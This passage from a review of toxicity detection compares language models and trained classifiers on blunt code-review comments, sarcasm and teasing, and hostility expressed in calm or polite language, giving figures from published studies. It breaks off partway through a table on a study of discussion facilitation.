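*Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) compared eight language models as toxicity detectors, giving them all the same definition and rules for borderline cases. GPT-5-mini caught 98% of the toxic texts, but half of its flags were wrong. GPT-5.4-mini, a newer model from the same company, scored best on every measure except recall, with a kappa of 0.72. Replacing a model with its successor can therefore change which type of error is more common, even when the instructions stay the same. GPT-5-mini's 50% precision applies only to the mix of texts in that sample. With the same error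 rates, its precision would be lower where toxic texts are rarer.

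## Blunt requests and harsh criticism in software projects

Toxic messages are also rare in open-source software projects, where anyone can read the code and propose changes to it. Acceptable messages there are unusually blunt, because people routinely give each other orders and criticise each other's work in public. A detector that mistakes bluntness for aggression will therefore raise many false alarms. Personal attacks do occur, however, and a detector that ignores harsh language altogether will miss them.

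### What a review comment is

In code review, one person inspects a change that another has proposed to a program before the project accepts it. A review comment is a note about the proposed change, such as "This crashes on an empty list. Check the length first." On GitHub, a site that hosts many projects, a proposed change is called a pull request. Maintainers decide which changes to accept.

Ferreira, Cheng and Adams (2021), in *The "Shut the f**k up" Phenomenon*, studied reviews of changes to the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Its maintainers reject about two thirds of submitted changes, and a typical maintainer receives hundreds of emails a day, so they have little time to soften their refusals.

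*Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) describes a toxic review comment as one that attacks the author rather than constructively criticising the code. The comments below are invented.

| Comment | Target | Verbal aggression? |
|---|---|---|
| "Remove this loop. It does nothing." | The code | No |
| "This patch is a mess and I won't accept it." | The code | No, though it is rude |
| "Kill the child before you exit." | A running program | No, "kill" means stop and a "child" is a program that another one started |
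| "You have no business writing software." | The author | Yes |
| "Did a toddler write this?" | The author, by way of the code | Yes |

Ferreira and colleagues count a needlessly disrespectful tone as uncivil when it is directed at the forum or the topic, not only at the author. Under that definition, one of their examples of name calling is an email that calls a piece of documentation a "completely useless blurb". A detector of verbal aggression should not flag that email, but a test based on their labels would count this as a miss.

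### What earlier classifiers confused

Sarker, Turzo and Bosu (2020) note in *A Benchmark Study of the Contemporary Toxicity Detectors on Software Engineering Interactions* that general toxicity tools may flag ordinary technical words such as "kill", "junk" and "dump" as toxic. The tools they tested did worse on code reviews than on developers' informal chat.

Later classifiers were trained on software discussions but still had trouble with tone. *Incivility Detection in Open Source Code Review and Issue Discussions* (Ferreira, Rafiq and Cheng, 2022) compared BERT, a small language model from 2018 trained on labelled sentences, with six simpler methods. In this study, even abrupt commands counted as civil. BERT misclassified 22% of the commands in the Linux emails, and the simpler methods misclassified 44–89%.

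The researchers also tried giving BERT the previous email. The table shows how often it misclassified sentences with each tone.

| Tone in the Linux emails | Correct label | Errors without the previous email | Errors with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly joke | Civil | 29% | 0% |
| Command | Civil | 22% | 0% |
| Irony | Uncivil | 17% | 14% |
| Threat | Uncivil | 15% | 0% |
| Vulgarity | Uncivil | 15% | 25% |

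The improvement on commands is weak evidence, because the percentages are consistent with a set of just nine commands, of which BERT got two wrong. Context also made BERT worse overall. In a separate task, finding emails with any noticeable tone, its precision and recall both fell by 21 percentage points, to 67% and 71%. The researchers suspect that the relevant context is often more complex than the previous email alone.

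Mishra and Chatterjee (2023), in *Exploring ChatGPT for Toxicity Detection in GitHub*, tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, which needed no training on labelled comments. The test set had 1,597 GitHub comments, of which 102 were toxic. When simply asked whether a comment contained toxicity, the model found 94% of the toxic comments, but only 49% of the comments it flagged were toxic. An earlier trained classifier found only 42% of the toxic comments in the same data, but 91% of the comments it flagged were toxic.

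A longer prompt that defined several levels of toxicity did worse, with 33% precision and 78% recall. The researchers counted every answer of "slightly toxic or hard to say" as toxic, even though that answer also covered uncertain cases, so this result does not show that the definitions hurt performance.

Mishra and Chatterjee examined all 106 errors the model made with the simple question. Sixteen involved sarcasm or irony, and in six the model missed arrogance or passive aggression. Another 23 were false alarms on comments without openly offensive words, including one that told a user "You have nobody to blame but yourself." The researchers attributed 46 errors to incorrect human labels. If all 46 were comments the model correctly flagged, its precision was about 72%. However, the researchers reviewed only the comments on which the model and the labels disagreed, so they could not find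 comments that both got wrong.

### A small model with people checking its doubtful cases

A much larger study, *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (Rahman, Imran and Damevski, 2026), combined a language model with human review. Its dataset contains 124,757 English conversations from 340 active and popular projects. Each conversation began between January 2024 and January 2025 and had at least one reply. Every project had either a code of conduct or a conversation that its maintainers had locked, which suggests that somebody was moderating the project.

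The researchers labelled the conversations in four steps:

1. Ministral 3 14B, a small open model, reads the whole conversation and labels it toxic or not.
2. In the same answer, it scores eight features from 0 to 10. These include hostility toward a person, hostility toward code or a process, dismissiveness, rising tension and signs of agreement.
3. A separate program uses the eight scores to predict which labels are probably wrong. It learned to do this from 898 conversations that people had already labelled.
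4. People read the doubtful conversations and decide the final labels.

The prompt defines a conversation as toxic if its language is rude, dismissive, mocking or hostile enough that it "could make a reasonable contributor feel unwelcome". The definition separates attacks on people from strong language about the project's work, and allows harsh technical criticism that remains professional. It is still broader than verbal aggression, since a dismissive reply may not attack anyone.

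The separate program marked 1,874 conversations as doubtful, or 1.5% of the total. Two of the researchers reviewed them in about 16 hours, and at that pace reviewing every conversation would have taken more than 1,000 hours. The researchers changed 169 labels, 155 of them from acceptable to toxic, so the model's mistakes in the doubtful cases were mostly missed toxicity.

Of the eight scores, those for rising tension, subtle criticism, and hostility toward code or a process were by far the most useful for predicting errors. The score for hostility toward a person helped little. Open insults were evidently fairly easy for the model to classify, while heated technical arguments were hard.

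Two simpler ways of finding doubtful labels failed on the 898 conversations. The first used Ministral's own confidence, and even the best cut-off caught only 14% of its errors. For the second, Rahman and colleagues compared Ministral's labels with those of another model, Qwen3 14B. The two disagreed on 87 conversations, but Ministral was wrong in only about four of these. In the full set, when Ministral was wrong, Qwen3 usually made the same mistake.

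### What an accuracy of 99.9% leaves out

Rahman and colleagues estimate that 99.90% of their final labels are correct. Only 946 conversations (0.76%) were labelled toxic, so labelling every conversation non-toxic would be about 99.2% accurate. The results of a further check allow estimates of precision and recall.

For that check, the researchers reviewed 5,000 conversations that the separate program had not marked as doubtful. Four of the 4,800 that the model had labelled acceptable were toxic, and seven of the 200 that it had labelled toxic were acceptable. At these rates, the whole collection would contain about 102 remaining misses and 27 remaining false alarms.

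| | Model alone | After human review |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic conversations found | 764 | 919 |
| Toxic conversations missed | 257 | 102 |
| Acceptable conversations labelled toxic | 41 | 27 |
| Precision | 95% | 97% |
| Recall | 75% | 90% |

The recall figures are uncertain because the estimate of 102 misses rests on four conversations. Within the researchers' margin of error, the true number could be from about 30 to 260, which would put the final recall between 78% and 97%.

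The model's precision is remarkable given how rare toxicity is in this setting, and was possible only because the model wrongly flagged about 0.03% of acceptable conversations, far below the rates in the Wikipedia and news-comment tests. Some of the difference may come from the conversations themselves, since half were no longer than 41 words and many must have been purely technical. The reviewers also saw the model's label and explanation while judging the doubtful conversations, which may have made them more likely to agree with the label.

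A larger model is not necessarily better at this task. Nemotron 3 Super, which has 120 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), correctly labelled all 696 acceptable conversations in the smaller collection but missed half of the 202 toxic ones.

The small model still raised seven false alarms in the check of 5,000 conversations. In three, someone's suggestions had been discarded, and in two, a user was impatient about an unfixed bug. The other two involved spam and name-calling. In three of the four conversations the model missed, people disagreed in tone about a report or proposed change that was closed without a resolution. Discarded suggestions and unresolved reports appear in both kinds of error, but eleven cases are too few to establish a pattern.

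A classifier can also do very well on its own test data and fail on new conversations. *Real-Time Toxicity Filtering for Open-Source Code Reviews* (Anindya, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) presents ToxiShield, a browser extension that flags toxic review comments and suggests politer versions. Its detector, a trained BERT model, reached an F1 of 0.97 on the researchers' own data, about a quarter of which was toxic. When Rahman and colleagues trained the same detector and ran it on their 5,000 conversations, its F1 was 0.148 and its accuracy was 84%, which together mean that only about one in ten of its flags was right.

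That comparison is unfair to ToxiShield because its detector was trained on single comments but tested on whole conversations, and because the 5,000 conversations excluded those that Ministral was most likely to get wrong. Still, ToxiShield's known errors are consistent with its poor result. The detector sometimes mistakes technical terms for profanity and misses mockery and passive aggression. ToxiShield's comment rewriter treated a suggestion to rename a variable as toxic because the new name contained the word "disgusting".

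Asking a general language model to identify the target of hostility did not solve the problem either. When Anindya and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, sort toxic comments into 11 kinds, it often mislabeled toxicity directed at an object as an insult, profanity or trolling, or as non-toxic.

### Said outright or only implied

Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson's 1987 theory of politeness helps separate bluntness from hostility. They observed that requests and criticism can threaten a person's public self-image, and they described four ways of making them. The examples are invented comments on the same faulty patch.

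- **Bald on-record:** the speaker says it outright, without softening. "This fails when the file is missing. Fix it."
- **Positive politeness:** the speaker shows warmth or solidarity. "Nice work! Let's handle the missing file too."
- **Negative politeness:** the speaker tries not to impose. "Sorry to bother you, but could you perhaps check the missing-file case?"
- **Off-record:** the speaker only hints. "I wonder what happens when the file is missing."

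None of these comments is aggressive, and someone can insult a person in any of the four ways, including politely. The categories describe how openly and gently a person speaks, so a model can recognise bald speech without recognising aggression.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy*, tested how well their judge model, GPT-5.6 Luna, could sort remarks into the four categories. They compared its answers with labels for 135 remarks from an earlier study. The model agreed with 70% of the labels. It recognised all 31 bald remarks but only one of the 14 off-record ones.

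The remarks came from Zhao and Hawkins (2025), *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*. People and language models had to imagine that an acquaintance asked for feedback on something like a presentation or a concert. The instructions gave the speaker's true opinion as a rating from zero to three hearts, and sometimes specified whether the speaker wanted to be kind, informative or both.

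Li and colleagues attribute the judge's failure on off-record remarks to this private rating. The labellers knew when a speaker had given the presentation zero hearts, so they could recognise "It was interesting" as evasive criticism and label it off-record. The judge was given only the words, which could equally be mild praise.

This explanation is convincing, but it accounts for only some of the errors. The judge got about 40 of the 135 remarks wrong, and only 13 of those were off-record. The rest involved the two kinds of politeness, where knowing the speaker's opinion seems to matter less. Zhao and Hawkins also had GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet draft the labels before people checked and corrected them, so the labels were not purely human judgements.

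The perfect score on bald remarks also calls for caution, because a judge that called almost everything bald would find all 31 too, and Li and colleagues do not report how often the judge applied that label wrongly. The judge agreed with 91% of the labels on a second set, made up of messages from a social deduction game. That set left out the harder messages, since it included only the 43 of 52 on which two researchers had independently agreed.

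Removing the private rating makes the test more realistic, because neither a message classifier nor the patch's author ever sees the reviewer's private opinion of the patch. The author may still be able to guess it from earlier reviews or from how warmly the reviewer usually writes.

### When is a command aggressive?

The SpeakSoftly app's definition includes commands in the messages to intercept, whereas both studies by Ferreira and colleagues count a command as civil unless the sentence also contains something uncivil. The studies' approach suits software projects better. A typical command in the 2021 study told a developer not to send a patch as an attachment. Eight of the 112 uncivil emails contained a command, but something else made them uncivil.

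The same order can sound very different from one situation to another. In these invented cases, someone writes "Undo this change now."

| Who writes it, and when | How it probably comes across |
|---|---|
| A maintainer to a colleague, while the change is deleting users' files | An urgent and reasonable instruction |
| A maintainer to a newcomer who corrected a spelling mistake | Needlessly harsh |
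| A user to an unpaid volunteer, about the colour of a button | Presumptuous |
| A reviewer who has already asked politely four times | Impatient, perhaps with good reason |

None of the four messages attacks the reader, so a detector of verbal aggression should not flag any of them. The command would become aggressive if the writer added contempt, a demeaning label or a threat, as in "Undo this change now, you halfwit." A detector of incivility has a harder task, because it would have to tell the four cases apart even though the words are the same.

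The speaker's role matters most when a command contains a threat. Maintainers can block people, so "Stop posting this or I'll ban you" may be a legitimate warning from a maintainer but intimidation from anyone else. Rahman and colleagues quote a maintainer who responded to repeated spam with an order to stop and "Last warning!" They present this as hostile moderation, but Feng and colleagues' Wikipedia prompt exempts administrative warnings, which would probably include this one.

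Maintainers' comments can still be toxic, however. Rahman and colleagues examined the 16 people who took part in at least ten toxic conversations. Fifteen had administrative rights in at least one project, and all fifteen had written toxic comments as well as moderating other people's. One comment told a user to shut up, install Windows 10 and "Get a life." A detector that treated every maintainer's comments as acceptable would miss such attacks.

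Maintainers are not necessarily ruder than other developers. They sent 77% of the uncivil Linux emails in the 2021 study, but among people who had sent at least one such email, maintainers averaged 2.05 uncivil emails and other developers 1.62, a difference that could be due to chance.

Urgency can justify an order that would otherwise seem curt, but a classifier can recognise the urgency only if the message or the conversation mentions the emergency. Someone trying to stop a program from deleting files may not take the time to explain why. The false alarms on users who were impatient about bugs show that a model can flag a message for sounding impatient even when it attacks nobody.

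Repeating a request can make it sound harsher. Ferreira and colleagues count impatience as uncivil, including frustration at having to repeat the same information. A reviewer who writes "Please run the tests" for the fifth time may be obviously irritated, but a classifier given only the latest message cannot distinguish it from a plain first request.

Culture and language affect how direct a message sounds. The same researchers surveyed 22 participants in a session at a conference for Linux developers, and 12 named differences in language and culture as a cause of uncivil communication. The participants also judged an email that two sentiment-analysis tools had rated negative. Half called it civil, 30% called it uncivil and 20% were unsure.

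The man who had received the email happened to be in the room. He explained that the sender was a colleague of 20 years and not a native English speaker. He said the email should be read in light of their familiarity, the sender's first language and culture, and the rest of the conversation. A newcomer in the same conversation had not understood the message.

The email suggests how a model could wrongly flag people who write in a second language, since they may know the English imperative but not the phrases that native speakers use to soften it. One email cannot show which languages favour directness, or how much more often a model flags second-language writers. The GitHub study by Rahman and colleagues cannot show this either, because it included only English conversations and did not compare error rates by the writers' first language.

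## Sarcasm and teasing

People who are being sarcastic or teasing don't mean their words literally, so a classifier that relies on the literal wording can mistake a hostile remark for praise because the words are kind, or flag an affectionate tease because the words are harsh. The messages below are invented.

| Message | Wording | Meaning | Error if the classifier goes by the wording |
|---|---|---|---|
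| "What a generous present. You must have searched the shops for weeks." | Kind | Kind | None |
| "What a generous present. You must have searched the petrol station for whole minutes." | Kind | Contemptuous | Miss |
| "You monster, you hid chocolate in my suitcase! I miss you already." | Harsh | Affectionate | False alarm |
| "You monster, you read the letters in my suitcase. Don't call me again." | Harsh | Hostile | None |

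These messages contain enough clues to make their meaning clear, but many real messages don't. "Nice work" may be praise or ridicule, depending on what the other person has just done. The SpeakSoftly prompts that mention sarcasm cover only the "very obvious" kind, so the remark about the petrol station might well go unflagged.

### How well models recognise sarcasm

In 2024, language models seemed to be worse at recognising sarcasm than much smaller models trained for the task. *SarcasmBench* (Zhang, Zou and colleagues, 2024) tested eleven language models on six datasets of tweets and forum posts. It used three kinds of prompt: a plain question, the question with a few labelled examples, and examples with step-by-step reasoning. GPT-4 did best of the eleven, with an average F1 of about 0.68 when given two examples. RoBERTa, a small model trained on labelled texts, averaged about 0.73. Asking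 GPT-4 to reason step by step lowered its score.

The gap between GPT-4's and RoBERTa's F1 scores may come largely from how the scores were calculated. GPT-4's F1 is for sarcastic texts only, while RoBERTa's appears to be an average of the scores for sarcastic and sincere texts, which is usually higher when sarcasm is rare. On iSarcasmEval, a set of tweets in which about one in eight was sarcastic, GPT-4 was right slightly more often than RoBERTa (79.3% against 78.9%) but had a lower F1 (0.52 against 0.64). Averaged over both kinds of tweet, GPT-4's F1 would be about 0.70.

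Later comparisons also favoured small trained models. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found this in *Commander-GPT* for posts that combine text and images. In *Small Wins Big*, Majumder and Sen (2026) compared four open language models with DistilBERT, a small trained model, on Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. DistilBERT was right 84% of the time, compared with 62% for the best of the others, Llama 3.1 with a few examples.

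That result is weak evidence about personal messages. The texts were news headlines that Gemini 2.5 Pro had translated into Hinglish, and the sarcastic ones came from the satirical newspaper The Onion. DistilBERT was trained on more than 20,000 headlines from the same two sources as the test, so it could learn The Onion's style, while the language models were given at most a few examples. The four open models were also much less capable than the best models of early 2026.

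Newer models are much better at a closely related task, distinguishing between genuine politeness, mock politeness and open rudeness. *Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers* (Kang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with lines from the Chinese television drama *Empresses in the Palace*, in which rivals at court attack each other with compliments. One rival congratulates a newly pregnant woman on conceiving within days, when everyone present knows that the Emperor has hardly visited her. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.7 Flash classified the lines correctly 89.6% of the time, compared with 59.4% for GPT-5.

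Some of this success may come from knowing the story. When Kang and colleagues changed the characters' names, the accuracy of another leading model, Qwen3.8-Max, fell from 68% to 58% on a subset of the questions. Adding a textbook definition of mock politeness to the prompt lowered accuracy by 5 to 16 percentage points in all three models they tried. More reasoning helped some models, but Qwen3.8-Max did best with its reasoning switched off.

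### Looking for a contradiction

One way to help a model past the literal meaning is to make it compare the wording with the intention. Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Is Sarcasm Detection A Step-by-Step Reasoning Process in Large Language Models?*, call this the chain of contradiction. It has three steps:

1. The model identifies the surface sentiment from keywords, emotional phrases and emojis.
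2. It works out the true intention from rhetorical devices, style, unusual punctuation and common sense.
3. It compares the two. If they don't match, it labels the text sarcastic.

The table gives the average F1 on four datasets, counting sarcastic and sincere texts equally.

| Model | Plain question | General step-by-step reasoning | Chain of contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.733 | 0.726 | 0.747 |
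| GPT-4o | 0.678 | 0.557 | 0.707 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.449 | 0.449 | 0.449 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 0.432 | 0.421 | 0.413 |

The method helped the two stronger models slightly but did not help the two small ones. Most of the gain came from one dataset of short tweets, which researchers had found through hashtags such as #irony. Claude's F1 on this dataset rose from 0.75 to 0.82, but its average F1 on the other three fell slightly. Short tweets like "I love Mondays" suit the method because they put a cheerful word next to an unpleasant situation.

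Adding examples had mixed effects. With ten labelled examples, the method's score rose to 0.79 for Claude but fell to 0.66 for GPT-4o.

The method also labels some sincere posts as sarcastic, including "Apples and oranges. We're not demanding that they have abortions either." This is ordinary disagreement, so a detector that treated sarcasm as a sign of hostility would raise a false alarm. The sarcastic posts it missed include a condescending one that began "You are aware that words have more than one meaning, right?" Yao and colleagues attribute such misses to background knowledge that the method doesn't capture. A simpler explanation is that the post's unfriendly tone matches its meaning, so it doesn't contain the contradiction that the method detects.

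The final step tests for sarcasm rather than aggression. Applied correctly to the invented messages above, the method would label the petrol-station remark and the chocolate message sarcastic, because the wording of each contradicts its meaning, and the message about the letters sincere. An app that blocked sarcasm would therefore stop an affectionate message and deliver an open insult. The second step is the useful part, because a developer could ask the model for the intended meaning and then whether that meaning attacks the person.

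### What the published errors look like

The simplest error is to read sarcasm literally. In Zhang and colleagues' examples, Claude 3 took "i love doing laundry" as sincere, although the dataset labels it sarcastic. Some people do like laundry, and a reader can't tell from the sentence alone whether the writer does.

Other cases become clear with background knowledge. The best-performing trained model in Majumder and Sen's test missed the satire in a headline announcing that Bush had been elected president of Iraq. A reader who doesn't know who Bush was has no reason to find this odd. Private jokes also depend on background knowledge, but only a few people have it.

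Hashtags can also affect whether a model detects sarcasm. GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 all recognised the sarcasm in a tweet that began "I just love" and ended with "#not". But GPT-4 missed a self-mocking tweet about eating a quarter of a pan of brownies, despite the tags "#damnit" and "#notagain". These examples are too few to show how heavily the models rely on hashtags. Researchers found many of the sarcastic tweets in the datasets by searching for such tags, which people rarely add to private messages, so a model that scores well on tweets may do worse in a chat app.

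All three models also labelled "I just love not hanging out with my boyfriend" as sarcastic, though the dataset labels it as not sarcastic. Zhang and colleagues suspect the models learned to associate "I just love" with sarcasm. However, many people would also read the sentence as sarcastic, so the dataset's label may be wrong.

Teasing causes the opposite error, a false alarm. In *Sarc7*, Gao, Jeong and colleagues (2025) tested five models on dialogue from television comedies. When one friend told another, "Like you, you big liar!", every model called it obnoxious sarcasm, defined as rude or provocative sarcasm aimed at others. The human label was "not sarcastic", and the researchers describe the exchange as playful. They had tried asking the models to compare the emotion of the remark with that of the situation, but the words themselves suggested disgust. Compared with step-by-step reasoning,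 this emotion-based prompt helped Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognize most kinds of sarcasm, but it reduced the model's accuracy on remarks that were not sarcastic from 91% to 66%.

### Is the sarcasm meant to hurt?

Friends use sarcasm to joke and show closeness as well as to hurt, but some definitions include an intent to hurt. *BoN Appetit Team at LeWiDi-2025* (2025) reproduces a prompt that defines sarcasm as saying the opposite of what one means "in order to hurt someone's feelings or to criticize something in a humorous way". A model that follows this definition must treat a friendly joke either as criticism or as not sarcastic.

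The best evidence on telling hostile from harmless sarcasm comes from *SarcasTraps* (Metin and Keküllüoğlu, 2026). They collected 479 entries from the Turkish discussion site Ekşi Sözlük, and three native speakers labelled each entry separately for sarcasm and for hate speech. Under the heading "Do the Freemasons or the Jews rule the world?", one user answered that minibus and taxi drivers do. The labellers called this sarcastic but not hateful. In another entry, a user pretended to sympathise with Syrian refugees at a beach, and the labellers called it both sarcastic and hateful.

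The researchers asked two language models, GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B, whether each entry was hateful. They also tested small models trained on earlier Turkish hate-speech data, including BERTurk. The rates below are calculated from the precision and recall they report.

| | GPT-4.1 | Llama 3.3 70B | BERTurk, trained on tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable entries flagged, not sarcastic | 26% | 42% | 20% |
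| Acceptable entries flagged, sarcastic | 55% | 60% | 23% |
| Hateful entries missed, not sarcastic | 1% | 2% | 18% |
| Hateful entries missed, sarcastic | 18% | 24% | 60% |

Sarcasm made both kinds of error more common in all three models. The trained model mostly missed sarcastic hate, especially mock praise. The language models caught most of the hate but also flagged more than half of the harmless sarcasm, much of which was political criticism. They seem to have detected mockery without identifying its target.

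These rates would not hold on an ordinary forum, because Metin and Keküllüoğlu deliberately chose discussions where hostility was likely. Their test covers attacks on groups but not on individuals. Harmless sarcasm about politics also differs from affectionate teasing, and neither language model is recent.

Other evidence is less direct. Gao and colleagues had models sort sarcasm into seven kinds, including obnoxious and self-deprecating. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reasoning step by step, recognised about a quarter of each of these two kinds, while an extra human labeller recognised 67% of the obnoxious remarks and 87% of the self-deprecating ones. When the models were uncertain, they tended to choose "deadpan" or "not sarcastic", neither of which shows whether a remark was an attack.

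Hostile and friendly sarcasm may also use different words. Jang and Frassinelli (2024), in *Generalizable Sarcasm Detection Is Just Around The Corner, Of Course!*, trained small models on sarcasm from debate forums, which is often angry and contains swearing. The models reached an F1 of 0.77–0.80 on other posts from the forums, but only 0.37–0.53 on two collections where friendly mocking is common. The forum posts were also about four times as long, so hostility may not explain the whole difference. Still, a developer who tests a detector only on forum sarcasm will learn little about how it handles jokes between friends.

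There is even less evidence about teasing between individuals. In an interview study, *A Critical Reflection on the Use of Toxicity Detection Algorithms* (2024), one participant pointed out that friends may call each other "bitch" without offence, and that a model might flag it anyway. The warning is plausible but comes without a measured error rate. Kang and colleagues' test of the newest models has no category for affectionate insults, so GPT-6 Astra's high score doesn't show that it would let the chocolate message through.

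Some of the data for a better test already exist. *Laughing at you or with you* (2021) uses about 10,000 pairs of forum posts that crowd workers labelled for sarcasm and, separately, for whether the reply was respectful or insulting and nice or nasty. A researcher could use the sarcastic replies to measure how well a current model separates the nasty ones from the rest. Forum users are mostly strangers, though, so a test for a couples' app would need messages from people who know each other.

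### Labels from authors and labels from readers

The labels in a sarcasm benchmark can come from the writer of a text or from its readers. Reddit users often mark their own sarcasm with "/s", and *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025) uses such replies as a test. iSarcasmEval also uses tweets labeled by the people who wrote them. In most of the other collections, readers labeled the texts.

Writers and readers often disagree about whether a text is sarcastic. For *iSarcasm* (2019), a collection of tweets labelled by the people who wrote them, three readers also judged each tweet in the test set.

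| | Readers saw sarcasm | Readers saw none |
|---|---|---|
| Author meant sarcasm | 61 | 26 |
| Author did not | 50 | 322 |

By majority vote, the readers missed 30% of the intended sarcasm, and 45% of the tweets they judged sarcastic were not meant that way. This amounts to a recall of 70% and a precision of 55%. In the iSarcasmEval sample that Zhang and colleagues used, where sarcasm was rarer, the same error rates would give an F1 of about 0.53. GPT-4's 0.52, though low beside its other scores, may therefore be close to what human readers would achieve.

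Jang and Frassinelli compared the two kinds of label on the same texts. They asked people to reply to an imaginary friend or colleague in various situations and then rate their own replies for sarcasm, and had other people rate the replies too. When the small models could see the situation, their F1 was 0.72–0.73 with readers' labels and 0.67–0.68 with writers' labels. It makes sense that models match readers more closely, since both have to infer the writer's intention from the text.

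*Getting Reliable Annotations for Sarcasm in Online Dialogues* (2017) reports that people labelling forum posts agreed far less about whether a post was sarcastic than about whether it expressed disagreement. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.23 for sarcasm and 0.68 for disagreement.

The right label depends on what the software does. An app that warns senders before delivery should predict how the message will come across, so it should use readers' labels, ideally from people who know the couple. A writer who meant a joke may still want to know that it could sound cruel. A system that reports people for hostility needs evidence of what the author meant, since almost half of the texts that readers in *iSarcasm* labeled sarcastic were not meant that way.

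## Hostility in polite or reasoned language

The words of a sarcastic message often don't fit the situation, which is a clue to the sarcasm. Other hostile messages are calm or polite throughout, and the writer leaves the reader to work out the hurtful point. Suppose a club member writes, "Clubs with lots of retired members always lose money. Ours has just admitted twelve more." The message doesn't openly insult anyone, but retired readers will probably conclude that the writer doesn't want them there.

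Researchers often leave this kind of hostility out of their tests. *Can AI reliably detect online hate?* (Vergani, 2026) summarises a review of 56 studies, only 30.4% of which fully addressed implicit hate.

### Calm arguments against groups

*SoftHateBench* (Su, Inkpen and Japkowicz, 2026) tested twelve models on hostility towards groups expressed as reasonable-sounding argument. The researchers took recognisably hateful posts from existing collections and had a language model write calm arguments that lead towards the same conclusions without stating them.

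The test contains 4,745 of these arguments, covering 28 groups. Each also comes in two vaguer versions, one that only hints at the group and one that disguises the hostility. With the original posts, the test has 18,980 items.

Six of the models were general language models, three were older classifiers trained on labelled posts, and the other three were safety models trained specifically for moderation. The table shows what share of the hateful items some of them flagged.

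| Model | Original posts | Calm arguments | Group only hinted at | Hostility disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 91.6% | 70.4% | 49.4% | 49.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 97.4% | 73.5% | 56.8% | 42.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 83.0% | 35.7% | 18.4% | 24.6% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 78.7% | 48.9% | 28.6% | 10.7% |
| Qwen3Guard 4B (safety model) | 57.9% | 27.7% | 70.8% | 42.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B (safety model) | 71.2% | 16.5% | 5.2% | 0.6% |
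| Average of all twelve | 76.8% | 43.5% | 32.9% | 21.2% |

All twelve models flagged far fewer of the posts disguised as calm arguments than of the original posts. Specialised training didn't solve the problem, since the three safety models flagged an average of only 17.8% of the disguised posts. Reasoning before answering didn't solve it either, since GPT-OSS often does so but flagged a much lower share of the disguised posts than the smaller Gemma model.

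The models did worst on politics and social class, where hostility can look like ordinary debate. GPT-5 mini flagged 85% of the calm arguments against gay and lesbian people but only 20% of those against elites. Some of the misses on elites may be reasonable, because a calm attack on powerful people is hard to distinguish from political criticism.

The fall from 76.8% to 21.2% probably exaggerates how much harder calm hostility is to detect. Su and colleagues kept an original post only if most of eleven detectors flagged it, and several of those detectors were among the twelve models they tested, so the original posts were easier to detect. They also discarded any calm argument that a separate pair of classifiers caught, which made the remaining arguments harder to detect.

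Three human annotators checked 500 examples at each level, and the majority confirmed a hostile view in 85% of the calm arguments, 76% of those that only hint at the group and 64% of the disguised ones. GPT-5 mini's 49.8% on the disguised items is therefore better compared with 64% than with 100%.

The wording of the prompt may also have lowered the scores. The prompt for the general language models listed discriminatory content, slurs, threats and calls for exclusion, but not claims that a writer only implies. The models are no longer the newest, and Su and colleagues don't report a rerun with newer ones. GPT-6 Astra did well in Kang and colleagues' test of mock politeness, so current models may do better on these arguments too.

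### What a classifier has to infer

According to *Sledgehammer or Scalpel?* (2026), a model that detects implicit hate has to recover the hidden meaning, the target or the unstated reasoning. A model has to do the same to detect condescension in a message to one person. Suppose the chairman of a village hall writes to its volunteer treasurer: "How brave of you to take on the accounts! Next year we'll find you something with fewer numbers."

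| What to infer | In this message | A possible mistake |
|---|---|---|
| The implied claim | The treasurer can't cope with numbers | Taking the message as thanks and a kind offer |
| The target of the claim | The treasurer's ability | Taking it as a remark about how difficult the accounts are |
| The writer's stance | The chairman believes the claim and looks down on her | Flagging the treasurer when she quotes the message to complain about it |

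Models can go wrong at each of these points, as published errors show. *Language is Scary when Over-Analyzed* (2024) prompted models to spell out what misogynistic posts imply. In response to a joke about calling a wife a "sandwich making machine", the model wrote that the text made no generalisation about women. In response to "Put a stuffed animal between them and they fight over it", it wrote that men argue easily, although the collection consists of remarks that demean women.

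A writer's stance is difficult to judge because people repeat hostile remarks for different reasons. *ToxiFrench* (2025), a study of toxic comments in French, has separate categories for quoting a remark with approval, quoting it without approval, and cases where the writer's view is unclear. The small Llama model in Dragomir's test often failed to make this distinction.

Su and colleagues tested whether models fail because they can't work out the implied claim. When they added that claim to the prompt, the share of disguised items that Qwen3 4B flagged rose from 23.0% to 92.4%. They conclude that the models can recognise hostility but often miss the steps that lead to it.

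This is less impressive than it sounds, because the added claim was itself hostile, for example that a group harms the community. For the treasurer's message, the added claim would be that the chairman thinks she can't count. A real detector has to infer that insult itself, and must not infer one when a chairman is simply grateful. Su and colleagues also didn't test whether the model would flag acceptable texts if hostile interpretations were added to them.

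### When people and models disagreed completely

A facilitator encourages useful contributions to a discussion and discourages disruptive ones. *To Facilitate or Not to Facilitate* (Tsirmpas, Korre and Pavlopoulos, 2026) compares when people and language models would step in. The researchers trained ten experienced annotators in facilitation tactics, then had them read six-comment excerpts from Wikipedia, Reddit, public consultations and spoken debates. Six open models from 2024 and early 2025 did the same task.

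For each excerpt, people and models gave three ratings from 1 to 5:

- **Positive reinforcement** means stepping in to encourage something, such as a clear explanation or respectful disagreement.
- **Negative reinforcement** means stepping in to discourage something, such as an insult or a participant who dominates the discussion.
- **No reinforcement** means leaving the discussion alone.

The researchers combined the ratings into four labels: positive, negative, both or none. They picked 36 excerpts where nobody agreed with the models' majority label. The table shows all the individual labels for those excerpts.

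| Label | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 5% | 52% |
| Negative | 30% | 23% |
| Both | 4% | 19% |
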